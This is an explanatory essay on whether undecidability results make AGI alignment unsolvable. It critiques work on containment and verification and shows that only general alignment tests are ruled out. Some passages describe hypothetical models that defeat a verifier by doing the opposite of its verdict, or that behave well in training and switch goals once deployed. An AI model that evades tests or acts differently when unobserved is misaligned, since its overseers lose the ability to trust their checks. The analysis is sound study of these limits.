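# Do the limits of algorithms make AGI alignment unsolvable?

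## What alignment, algorithm and "unsolvable" mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want or value, including in situations its training did not cover. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some mathematicians, cognitive scientists and philosophers argue that nobody can align an AGI by algorithmic means, because alignment would require more than algorithms can do. Some of their arguments start from theorems about what computers cannot calculate and what formal systems cannot prove, and others from claims about human values, meaning or consciousness.

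If the arguments hold, researchers who try to align AI by technical means cannot reach their goal, and some policy proposals would have different effects than intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that this treats alignment as something to solve once and for all. If no solution exists, the pause would be a permanent ban. Großmann still concludes that alignment work reduces risk, but that it needs to be combined with political and institutional measures.

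### Stating the goal and getting the system to pursue it

In 1960, before alignment was a research field, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, urged people to check that the purpose they give a machine is the one "which we really desire". But people can state the wrong purpose. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). A programmer wanted a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised hits on the front bumper. The Roomba started driving backwards. Researchers call the task of stating the right goal outer alignment.

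Inner alignment is the task of getting the system to pursue a stated goal. Training shapes a system by its performance on the training cases, and a system can do well on those while following a rule that doesn't serve the goal in other cases. Another of Mitchell's stories is roughly an example of this. A researcher looked into an image classifier with suspiciously good results and found that it sorted pictures by how long each file took to open, which differed by class because the classes were stored in different databases. The goal of sorting pictures correctly was fine, but the program had learned a rule that matched it only on those files.

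Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, express this division mathematically. They assume a judge function J, a computable rule that takes an input i and an output o and returns "true" if o is acceptable for i. Outer alignment means writing a J that captures what people value. Inner alignment means building a model M for which J(i, M(i)) is true for every input i. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes nearly the same distinction between an "easy" problem of working out what people want from intelligent machines and a "hard" problem of ensuring that the machines adopt it. Fox places a third problem between these two, which is to state what people want precisely enough for a machine to interpret it.

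The division matters because the theorems about programs apply to inner alignment. Melo and colleagues can use those theorems only because they assume a computable J, and other critics dispute whether any computable rule could capture human values.

### Algorithms and the Church-Turing thesis

An algorithm is a finite set of exact rules that a person or machine can follow without understanding them. The logicians who made this idea precise in the 1930s had a human clerk in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity from the person carrying it out.

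In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the clerk with an abstract machine. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A table of rules fixes, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Two rules are enough for a machine that, started on a blank tape, prints 010101 and so on forever:

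- In state A, on a blank square, write 0, move right and go to state B.
- In state B, on a blank square, write 1, move right and go to state A.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that these idealisations make negative results very strong. If no Turing machine can perform a calculation, no computer that anyone could build can perform it either. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other machine as text on its tape and carries it out. Programs can therefore take other programs, or even their own text, as input. AI models are programs, so this theory applies to them. Running a standard neural network means computing a long series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions.

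The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a clerk can calculate by an effective method. No proof of it is generally accepted, because "effective method" is an informal notion. Turing called a closely related claim "something between a theorem and a definition". There is still good evidence for the thesis, because Church and Turing defined computability in ways that looked quite different, and their definitions turned out to pick out the same functions.

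A much stronger claim, the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, often goes by the same name. According to this thesis, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. This is a claim about physics, and Turing's analysis of clerks does not support it. Fox accepts a version of it, reasoning that quantum mechanics underlies everything, that quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and that Turing machines can simulate quantum computers, though far more slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as open. One of its examples comes from Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed in 1981 that a system obeying the ordinary wave equation can start from computable conditions and still behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature.

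Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can compute. The standard hypothetical example is a machine that takes one minute for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps within two minutes.

The difference between the two theses matters for arguments about human minds. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the Church-Turing thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain mental capacities. So a philosopher can accept Turing's claim about clerks and still hold that people can do things no algorithm can. But that philosopher must either reject the claim about physics or deny that minds are wholly physical.

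### Halting, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorems

Some programs finish and others run forever. It is often easy to tell which, but not always. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, because the conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input.

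No such algorithm exists. Suppose one did, called H. A programmer could then use H inside a second program, D. Given the text of any program p, D first uses H to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. Logicians call this a diagonal proof because it can be drawn as a table with every program down the side and every program's text along the top, where each cell records whether that program stops on that text. If H were always right, D would differ from each program in the cell on the diagonal, where that program receives its own text, so D could not be anywhere in the list.

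The proof shows that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops or runs forever. A class of questions that no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case is called undecidable. For any one program and input, though, either a trivial program that always outputs "stops" or one that always outputs "runs forever" is correct. The proof also does not produce a program for which nobody could ever discover the answer.

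Rice's theorem, which the American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result from halting to almost everything a program does. It concerns semantic properties, which depend on a program's outputs for given inputs and not on how the code is written. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *Rice's Theorem*, a section of the Open Logic Project's free logic textbook, contrasts questions about a program's text with questions about its behaviour. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program has more than 22 lines, but none can decide for every program whether it ever outputs an even number.

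The second example shows how the proof works. Given any program P and input i, we can write a new program that runs P on i, discards whatever P outputs, and then prints 2. The new program outputs an even number if and only if P stops on i. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program outputs an even number would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same construction works for other semantic properties, with some other suitable behaviour in place of printing 2.

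In 1931, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel found related limits on what mathematicians can prove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can check whether any purported proof is correct. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that in any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted.

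Gödel's method produces an example, a sentence G about numbers for which F proves this equivalence: G holds if and only if F contains no proof of G. Suppose that F did contain a proof of G. Then F could also establish that the proof exists, and by the equivalence it would refute G as well, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent it contains no proof of G, and G is true. (Showing that F cannot refute G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, which the logician J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936 with a different sentence.)

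The theorem concerns proof within one particular system. People often take it to mean that some truths are beyond all proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls a misunderstanding. Adding G to F as a new axiom makes G provable, although the enlarged system will have an unprovable sentence of its own. The theorem also does not cover every system. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is the standard first-order theory of the real numbers. Logicians call the sentence G "undecidable" because F can neither prove nor disprove it. The word has a different meaning for the halting problem, which is undecidable because no single algorithm answers all of its infinitely many questions.

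The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system with a little more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove that "0 = 1" is impossible to derive from those axioms. Set theory, a stronger system, can prove this, but anyone who doubted Peano arithmetic would have reason to doubt set theory too.

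### Three meanings of "unsolvable"

In its weakest sense, "alignment is unsolvable" means that no general test for alignment exists. A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and returns a verdict on whether it is aligned. It is sound if it never passes a misaligned system and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. The claim is that no algorithm can be both sound and complete and always reach a verdict for every possible system. Melo and colleagues defend this claim and stress that it concerns "arbitrary" systems, meaning systems from any source, built in any way.

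A stronger claim is that nobody can establish with certainty, for even one AGI, that it is aligned. Fox notes that certainty is a demanding standard because it requires a mathematical proof from a description of the system and of the desired behaviour. Großmann defends a version of this claim, granting that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions but denying that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. He allows that an algorithm can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can extend that verification to whatever the system becomes when it modifies itself.

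The strongest claim is that nobody can build an aligned AGI at all, with or without a proof.

If nobody can build an aligned AGI, nobody can have a guarantee for one, because a guarantee of something false is worthless. And if no AGI can come with a guarantee, there is no general test, since running the test on an aligned AGI would supply the guarantee. (This second step assumes that an aligned AGI is at least possible. If it is not, the rule "reject every AGI" is always right about AGIs, though hardly useful.)

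Even when no algorithm can check every program for a property, people can prove that particular programs have it, and can design programs to have it. No algorithm decides halting for every program, but a program that prints one word and ends does halt, and automatic provers have shown that particular Windows device-driver routines always return. Melo and colleagues give an example from machine learning, in which a model must report its confidence that a picture shows a cat as a number between 0 and 1. No algorithm can check every possible program for this property. But an engineer can add a final step that changes any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1, and then every model that halts with a number is guaranteed to report one in the range.

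An AGI can be aligned even if nobody can guarantee that it is, just as medieval cathedrals still stand although their masons could not have proved that they would. Gödel's sentence G is true although the formal system F cannot prove it. Gumbau Mezquita argues similarly that an AGI may be safe even if the chosen formal framework contains no proof of its safety.

The practical consequences differ. If there is no general test for alignment, engineers have to restrict themselves to designs they can check. If no guarantees are possible either, they have to rely on evidence and accept some risk. Only the strongest claim means that every AGI would be misaligned.

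### The four premises of a full argument

Suppose that a hotel owner is thinking of buying a robot butler, and a sceptic argues as follows.

1. Limit claim: no algorithm can tell when a guest is joking.
2. Requirement claim: serving guests as they wish requires telling when they are joking.
3. Exemption claim: human butlers can tell.
4. Capability claim: an algorithm can do all the other work of a butler without being able to tell.

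The sceptic concludes that the hotel could end up with a highly capable butler that no programmer can get to serve the guests the way they want. The sceptic attributes this to a flaw in algorithms that human staff don't share.

If the limit claim is false, some algorithm may be able to recognise jokes, so the owner has an engineering problem and should wait for a better robot. If the requirement claim is false, the robot's failure to recognise jokes may not matter, because it could simply ask whether the owner really wants forty pillows. The exemption claim is easier to overlook. If human butlers misread jokes just as badly, then either good service never depended on reading them or no guest has ever had good service, and in neither case has the sceptic found a problem specific to robots. If the capability claim is false, because a butler's other work also depends on catching jokes, then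 the robot is simply a bad butler. The owner will not buy it, and so will not end up with a machine that is capable but unmanageable.

Arguments about AGI have the same structure, with some task X in place of recognising jokes. The limit and requirement claims are enough to conclude that algorithms cannot align an AGI. The exemption claim makes this a defect specific to algorithms. The capability claim makes it a danger, because if that claim were false, the limit would prevent AGI from existing.

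All four premises have to be true of the same X, and such an X is hard to find. If X is deciding, for every program, whether it halts, the limit claim is a theorem, and the capability claim holds because people are generally intelligent without being able to do this. But their inability also makes the exemption claim false, and it is not obvious why aligning one AGI should require a verdict on every program. If X is instead grasping what matters to people in an unfamiliar situation, people can often do it and alignment plausibly requires it, but none of the theorems above shows that algorithms cannot. The capability claim is also open to doubt for this X. Mitchell doubts that intelligence can exist apart from goals and values that people insert afterwards, and finds no support for the idea in current psychology or neuroscience. If she is right, a machine with no grasp of what matters to people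 might not be generally intelligent either.

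## No program can test every AI for alignment

Several authors have applied the halting problem to AI safety. They prove that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe or aligned. The proofs are short and their core is sound. The dispute is about how much they matter to engineers, who only need to align the systems they build.

### A program that runs another program and then does harm

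In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a superintelligence locked in a perfectly secure box. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Experts can study the machine and decide whether to let it out. The researchers ask whether an algorithm could make that decision correctly every time.

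Alfonseca and colleagues treat the AI as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. Control(R, D) blocks R if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise.

To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and has two steps:

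1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people.

T only calculates and has no access to the outside world, so the first step is harmless. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I. If a working Harm function existed, applying it to HaltHarm would show whether T stops on I. That would solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

The step from Harm to containment depends on a strict definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" only if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, which requires a verifier that is both sound and complete. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious verifier that releases only programs it can prove harmless and keeps the rest contained. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can hope for is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate",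 but engineers can choose which errors to accept. The cautious verifier errs only by containing harmless programs, though these may include most of the programs worth having.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived, because no algorithm can decide which programs are superintelligent. Fox rejects this argument because Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and Fox suspects that intelligence depends on speed as well as on outputs. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to reply to each message, even if its replies had been identical. If Fox is right, intelligence is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable.

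Fox's objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof in the same way, because that proof relies directly on the halting problem, not on Rice's theorem. But HaltHarm is unusual in that it may calculate for a billion years before it does anything. Someone who only wants to test AI systems that respond within a reasonable time could still object that HaltHarm is not one of them.

### A model that does the opposite of the verdict

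Melo and colleagues prove a similar result about alignment, using the judge function J, which returns "true" if an output is acceptable for an input. They assume that J accepts at least one output for every input, and that for at least one input, i⁻, there is an output o⁻ that J rejects. Suppose that a verifier V takes the code of any model, along with the code of J, and always returns a correct verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned". A programmer could then build an adversarial model M′ that works as follows:

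1. Run V on the code of M′ itself and the code of J.
2. If V returns "misaligned", give an acceptable output for every input.
3. If V returns "aligned", give the unacceptable output o⁻ for the input i⁻.

Whatever V returns is wrong. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same trick. On an ordinary computer, M′ can examine its own code by copying the part of memory that holds it.

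Changing V to recognise M′ doesn't solve the problem, because the same construction would produce a new model that defeats the changed verifier. Keeping V secret doesn't help either, because V has to be right about every possible program, including one that contains a copy of V, even if nobody has written that program.

Melo and colleagues also give a more formal proof, which turns any halting question into an alignment question. Given a program M and an input i, they construct a new program that simulates M on i. If M stops, the new program then behaves in an aligned way. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything. A verifier that could determine whether the new program is aligned could therefore determine whether M stops.

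This version assumes that a program that never outputs anything is misaligned, which is reasonable if alignment means giving an acceptable answer to every input. But if alignment only means never giving an unacceptable answer, a silent program is aligned. Melo and colleagues do not discuss this second definition, but alignment is undecidable under it too. To prove this, the new program only has to give the unacceptable output o⁻ once M has stopped, which makes it misaligned exactly when M stops. HaltHarm already works like this, with harm in place of an unacceptable output.

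### One test for every program, or one argument for one program

Some readers took these results to mean that aligned AI is impossible. IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of Alfonseca's co-authors, presents the study as proof that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI" in its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. If that were right, much safety research would be pointless.

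The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which begins by observing that an argument like this one would seem to make all programs unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers want to know about the particular program they are going to run.

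CSER compares this with mathematics. No procedure can take any mathematical statement and either prove or refute it, but mathematicians can still prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, software engineers routinely predict some of the consequences of running a specific piece of code, and researchers in formal verification have proved mathematically that an operating system meets its specification. Engineers can also write code in a way that makes it easier to check.

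In the theorem, someone first commits to a test, and an opponent then picks a program that defeats it. An engineer instead picks the program first, looks for an argument that it is safe, and can rewrite the program and try again if no argument turns up. M′ is a problem for a verifier that must give a verdict on every program, but an engineer can refuse to use M′.

Bistagne's *Alignment is Hard: An Uncomputable Alignment Problem* proves the same kind of undecidability result as Melo and colleagues. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader raised the same objection, pointing out that the halting problem does not prevent people from constructing programs that provably halt. Bistagne agreed that the proof concerns testing for alignment, and considered changing the title to make this clear.

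Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are predictable. They also point out that people use smartphones even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. But they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they argue that choosing a particular program will not help.

### Systems that can run any program

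Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have to be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, so a question about the superintelligence would include questions about all the programs it might run. They grant that formal verification works for highly restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that people could not restrict a superintelligence in this way and still get its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Programmers would write it in a language that can express any algorithm, and it would take the state of the world as its input.

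The language an AI is written in proves little, since programmers use the same languages to write the program that prints "I am not dangerous". The ability to run any program doesn't prove much more. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that a superintelligence would have little use for them anyway, because it needs subroutines that are likely to finish and to help with the problem at hand. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER accepts this but argues that although people could work through any program by hand, they choose what to work on for reasons, and hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle.

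CSER's reply is less convincing for AI agents that write and run code, because nobody can list in advance all the programs such an agent might try. Melo and colleagues discuss fully autonomous agents that can write and run code beyond the constraints their developers set.

Engineers can still limit what those programs are able to do. Researchers can prove things about an operating system even though it runs whatever its users install. The HaltHarm proof relies on a similar separation, because it assumes that any T is harmless as long as it has no access to the outside world. If an AI runs unfamiliar code in isolation, its engineers may be unable to predict whether the code will finish, but they can set a time limit. They would also have to show that the AI acts safely on the results, which is harder, and isolating the code does not establish that.

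### One program in unlimited situations

Another reply to CSER is that choosing a single program doesn't always avoid undecidability, because that program may face an endless variety of situations. Suppose an engineer has built one assistant that runs any code a user sends, including code that calls HarmHumans. A monitor is supposed to predict, for each message, whether the assistant's response will do harm. No algorithm can do this correctly for every message, because a user can send HaltHarm with any T and I.

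It is still easy to tell that this assistant is misaligned, because it would run HarmHumans if a user sent that program on its own. The engineer has only this one question to answer, whereas the monitor has to answer a separate question for each of infinitely many possible messages. The engineer can also make the monitor's job easy by removing the assistant's ability to run HarmHumans.

The reply is stronger with an assistant whose misalignment is harder to detect. For any program T that needs no input, we can build an assistant that runs T from the beginning each time it receives a message, for one step on the first message, two steps on the second, and so on. The assistant gives a helpful answer unless T stops within those steps, in which case it does something harmful. This assistant is misaligned if and only if T eventually stops. No algorithm can decide whether T stops for every T, so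 no algorithm can decide which of these assistants are aligned.

Unlike HaltHarm, these assistants produce each answer with a limited and predictable amount of calculation. Requiring AI systems to respond promptly is therefore not enough to make a general test possible. However, the construction does need conversations of unlimited length. If there were a maximum length, a tester could in principle try every possible conversation, although there might be far too many to try in practice.

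Still, the proof concerns a family of assistants, one for each T. An engineer who built one of them would know which T it contained, and might also know that this T never stops.

Real environments cause a different difficulty that has little to do with undecidability. The proof uses a routine already labeled as harmful, but in practice the same email may be harmless to one recipient and disastrous to another. A proof that an assistant sends only harmless emails therefore needs an accurate description of the recipients. CSER concedes a similar point, that complex programs can have consequences nobody intended or foresaw. It regards this as a great potential source of risk, even though no theorem makes those consequences unpredictable.

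### Single programs that are hard to check

Even a single program can be hard to check. Suppose the hotel's robot butler has an extra routine. Every night, it takes the next even number, starting with 4, and looks for two primes that add up to it. If no such pair exists, it locks all the guests in their rooms. If the robot otherwise behaves perfectly, lasts forever and never runs out of memory, it is aligned if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

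Mathematicians have not settled the conjecture. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement in September 2026: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. All primes qualify, but so do numbers like 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3), so the robot could still find a counterexample to the original conjecture.

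The hotel's guests are in little danger for now. By 2013 the computer scientist Tomás Oliveira e Silva had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no counterexample. At one number a night, the robot would need more than five million billion years to pass that limit. A robot that checked a billion even numbers every second would pass it in about 63 years, and after that no check done so far could show that the guests were safe.

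A hard question about one program can also be settled later. Until recently, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, would have worked equally well in this example. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, which he had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. We can now prove that a robot that would misbehave only if the hypothesis were false will never misbehave. The undecidability theorems don't rule out settling such questions about individual programs.

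A proof about a program only helps if it proves the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this by deliberately misstating Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the target number, the misstated version used a subtraction that never goes below zero. The primes 3 and 3 then counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six separate proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated version is true. A proof about an AI could likewise be valid without showing that the AI is safe.

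Some robots would be harder to check than the one with the Goldbach routine. Suppose a robot works through all proofs in standard set theory and misbehaves if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the robot will never misbehave. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot then prove its own consistency, so proving that the robot is safe would require assumptions beyond those of set theory.

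CSER maintains that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. These robots fit that claim, since somebody had to devise them. But programs that are merely very hard to predict can arise without such effort. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the search for "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape of all the machines with the same number of states that eventually stop. Finding one requires working out which machines stop.

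When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, researchers believed that about 40 machines with only five states ran forever but could not prove it, although nobody had designed these machines to be difficult. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case. The champion was a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had discovered in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. For any given number of states, some algorithm identifies the busy beavers. But as Alfonseca and colleagues explain, the algorithm's complexity has to increase without limit as the number of states grows.

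### Systems that developers train first and test afterwards

A hotel owner who found the Goldbach routine in the robot's code would delete it without having to consider number theory. The owner could do this because someone wrote the routine and someone else can read it. Instead of writing a modern AI model's behaviour this way, developers choose an architecture, adjust a huge quantity of numbers until the model performs well in training, and then test the result.

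This makes their work look more like the task in the theorem. The reader who objected to Bistagne's paper first wrote that nobody would look for an aligned agent by generating random programs and testing each one, but on reflection added that many people seem to be doing roughly that.

The comparison is only partly fair, because training favours models that do well on the training cases rather than drawing at random from all possible programs. Developers also know the architecture, and a standard network performs a fixed number of operations each time it runs. If its inputs also have a fixed size, its alignment with a given judge function is decidable, though the calculation could be impractically long. The undecidability theorem therefore does not strictly apply to the networks that developers test.

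Like the imaginary verifier, developers lack knowledge of the program in front of them. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem because they understand triangles, and CSER's examples of successful verification involve software that engineers understood and often designed with a proof in mind. A developer who doesn't know what rule a model has learned has much less to base a proof on. Melo and colleagues mention the possibility that a large model does what its developers want during training and switches to another objective once people start using it. Such a model would defeat a test much as M′ does, but it would not need a copy of the test as long as it behaved differently when nobody was testing it.

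The theorem guarantees that every general test fails on some model, but those failures could be common or so rare that nobody will ever meet one. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such models, and how often. Melo and colleagues respond to the theorem by recommending that developers build models from components already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models after training.

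### The sense of "unsolvable" that the theorem supports

The theorem shows that alignment is unsolvable only in the weakest of the three senses: there is no general test for it, at least when programs can run, or receive inputs, without limit. It does not show that a guarantee is impossible for each individual AGI, let alone that every AGI will be misaligned. Either conclusion would follow only if the requirement claim were true and aligning one AGI involved judging all possible programs. None of the replies to CSER shows that aligning one AGI involves this.

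Regulators probably come closest to having to judge arbitrary programs, since they may have to assess whatever systems companies submit. Bistagne hoped that undecidability proofs would help convince regulators to ignore makers of opaque systems who claim they can detect whether an agent is aligned. The theorem justifies this if a company claims its detector works on every possible system, but not if the company has good evidence about one system. A regulator could also ask the company to submit a formal proof with the system. Finding such a proof may be extremely difficult, but an algorithm can check it.

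## From unpredictable behaviour to inevitable misalignment

The undecidability theorems leave open whether any particular AI is aligned. Some researchers go further and argue that every sufficiently general AI will be misaligned. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues present this as a mathematical result. They argue that the behaviour of a general AI is undecidable and "irreducible", that nobody can therefore fully predict or control it, and that perfect alignment is impossible.

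### Processes with no shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it. The two-rule Turing machine that prints 010101... is reducible. Every even-numbered symbol is 1, so we know the millionth symbol is 1 without running the machine.

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who introduced the idea in the 1980s, gives a pattern called Rule 30 as a likely example of an irreducible process. It starts with a row of white cells that has a single black cell in the middle. A cell in the next row is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

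- The cell above and to its left is black.
- The cell directly above it, or the one above and to its right, or both, are black.

Repeating this produces a triangle whose central column looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether there is a shortcut for computing the colour of a distant cell in that column.

An irreducible question can still be decidable. Anyone can find the colour of the millionth cell by working through a million rows. But this takes time, which matters if people need to know what an AI will do before it does it. They could find out by running a copy of the AI first, but only if they knew what inputs the original would receive.

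Irreducible processes can also have predictable features. The rule makes the Rule 30 triangle grow by exactly one cell on each side with every row, so we can tell without running it that the pattern won't reach a cell 100 places from the centre within 50 rows. Similarly, an engineer who can't predict what an AI will do may still be able to prove that it will never do a certain thing.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use "irreducible" differently. An earlier version of their paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), describes irreducible behaviour as behaviour that "cannot be reduced to understandable principles to be controlled". This makes irreducible behaviour uncontrollable by definition. They would still have to show that every general AI behaves this way, which doesn't follow from the lack of a computational shortcut.

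### An agent that settles only if a program halts

The proof is in the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, which treats an AI agent as a process that receives inputs, gives outputs and changes as it learns. The agent converges if its output for every input eventually settles on one answer, and diverges if its output for some inputs never settles.

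Take any Turing machine M and any input x. We can build an agent that simulates M on x in the background, getting a little further each time someone uses it, and that chooses its answers as follows:

1. As long as the simulation is running, it alternates between two answers.
2. Once M has halted, it gives the same answer every time.

This agent converges if and only if M halts on x. An algorithm that could determine whether any given agent converges would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

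The proof works, but it is about convergence, not alignment. A robot butler that settles on locking the guests in their rooms every night has converged but is misaligned, while one that alternates forever between two equally good breakfast menus can be aligned without converging. Melo and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a result about alignment, but it rules out only a general test for alignment.

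### From "no general test" to "inevitable"

Undecidability does not imply that misalignment is inevitable, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe their result as a proof of "the inevitability of misalignment". In fact, if alignment is undecidable for a class of AI systems, some systems in that class must be aligned. If they were all misaligned, a program that ignored its input and always printed "misaligned" would be right about every one, and alignment would be decidable for that class.

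The same is true of convergence. If M is a machine that halts immediately, the agent built from it settles immediately.

This leaves a loophole, because alignment could be undecidable for programs in general while every aligned program is too simple to be an AGI. To show that all AGIs are misaligned, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues need an argument about AGIs in particular, which they base on Gödel's theorem. They argue that an AGI must be able to express a broad range of mathematics, so it will come across true statements that its formal system cannot prove. It must then rely on rules of thumb or outside information, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. Engineers could restrict it to a weaker system such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, but then it would not be an AGI. Any second system they built to constrain the first would be incomplete too.

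However, a machine can respond predictably to a statement it cannot prove. A butler could search for a proof for one minute and then ask the owner what to do. A pocket calculator adds and multiplies predictably, even though the arithmetic of addition and multiplication is incomplete. Incompleteness would threaten alignment if the right action depended on an unprovable statement, but few of the choices a butler faces depend on one.

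### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

An AGI's actions may be good even if they are unpredictable. A beginner who plays chess against the world champion cannot predict the champion's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as the champion. But she can predict that she will lose. Similarly, people could expect good results from a very capable AI with good goals even if each of its actions surprised them. An AI would not be much use if it only suggested what its owner already had in mind.

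The beginner's prediction depends on knowing the champion's goal. If the champion had taken a bribe to lose, his skill would make his loss just as certain. With an AGI, people are unsure what the goal is. The chess example shows that an AGI can be both unpredictable and aligned, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular AGI is aligned.

The goal also determines only part of the result. The beginner knows she will be checkmated, but not which pieces will be left on the board. Similarly, if an AGI's goal leaves out something people care about, they may be able to predict that the AGI will achieve its goal but not what will happen to the thing left out.

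Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also claim that "steering an AI behaviour is equally impossible for exactly the same reason" as predicting it. But people often steer things they cannot predict. For example, a thermostat can keep a hotel room warm without a forecast of when guests will open the windows, because it measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold.

Engineers could steer even the agent in the proof by adding a rule that ends the simulation after the thousandth message and makes the agent give the same answer from then on. The agent would then converge whatever M does, so the engineers would never need to find out whether M halts.

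No algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether some message would make it settle. This is a weaker version of the claim, and it covers only messages, while engineers can also intervene in other ways.

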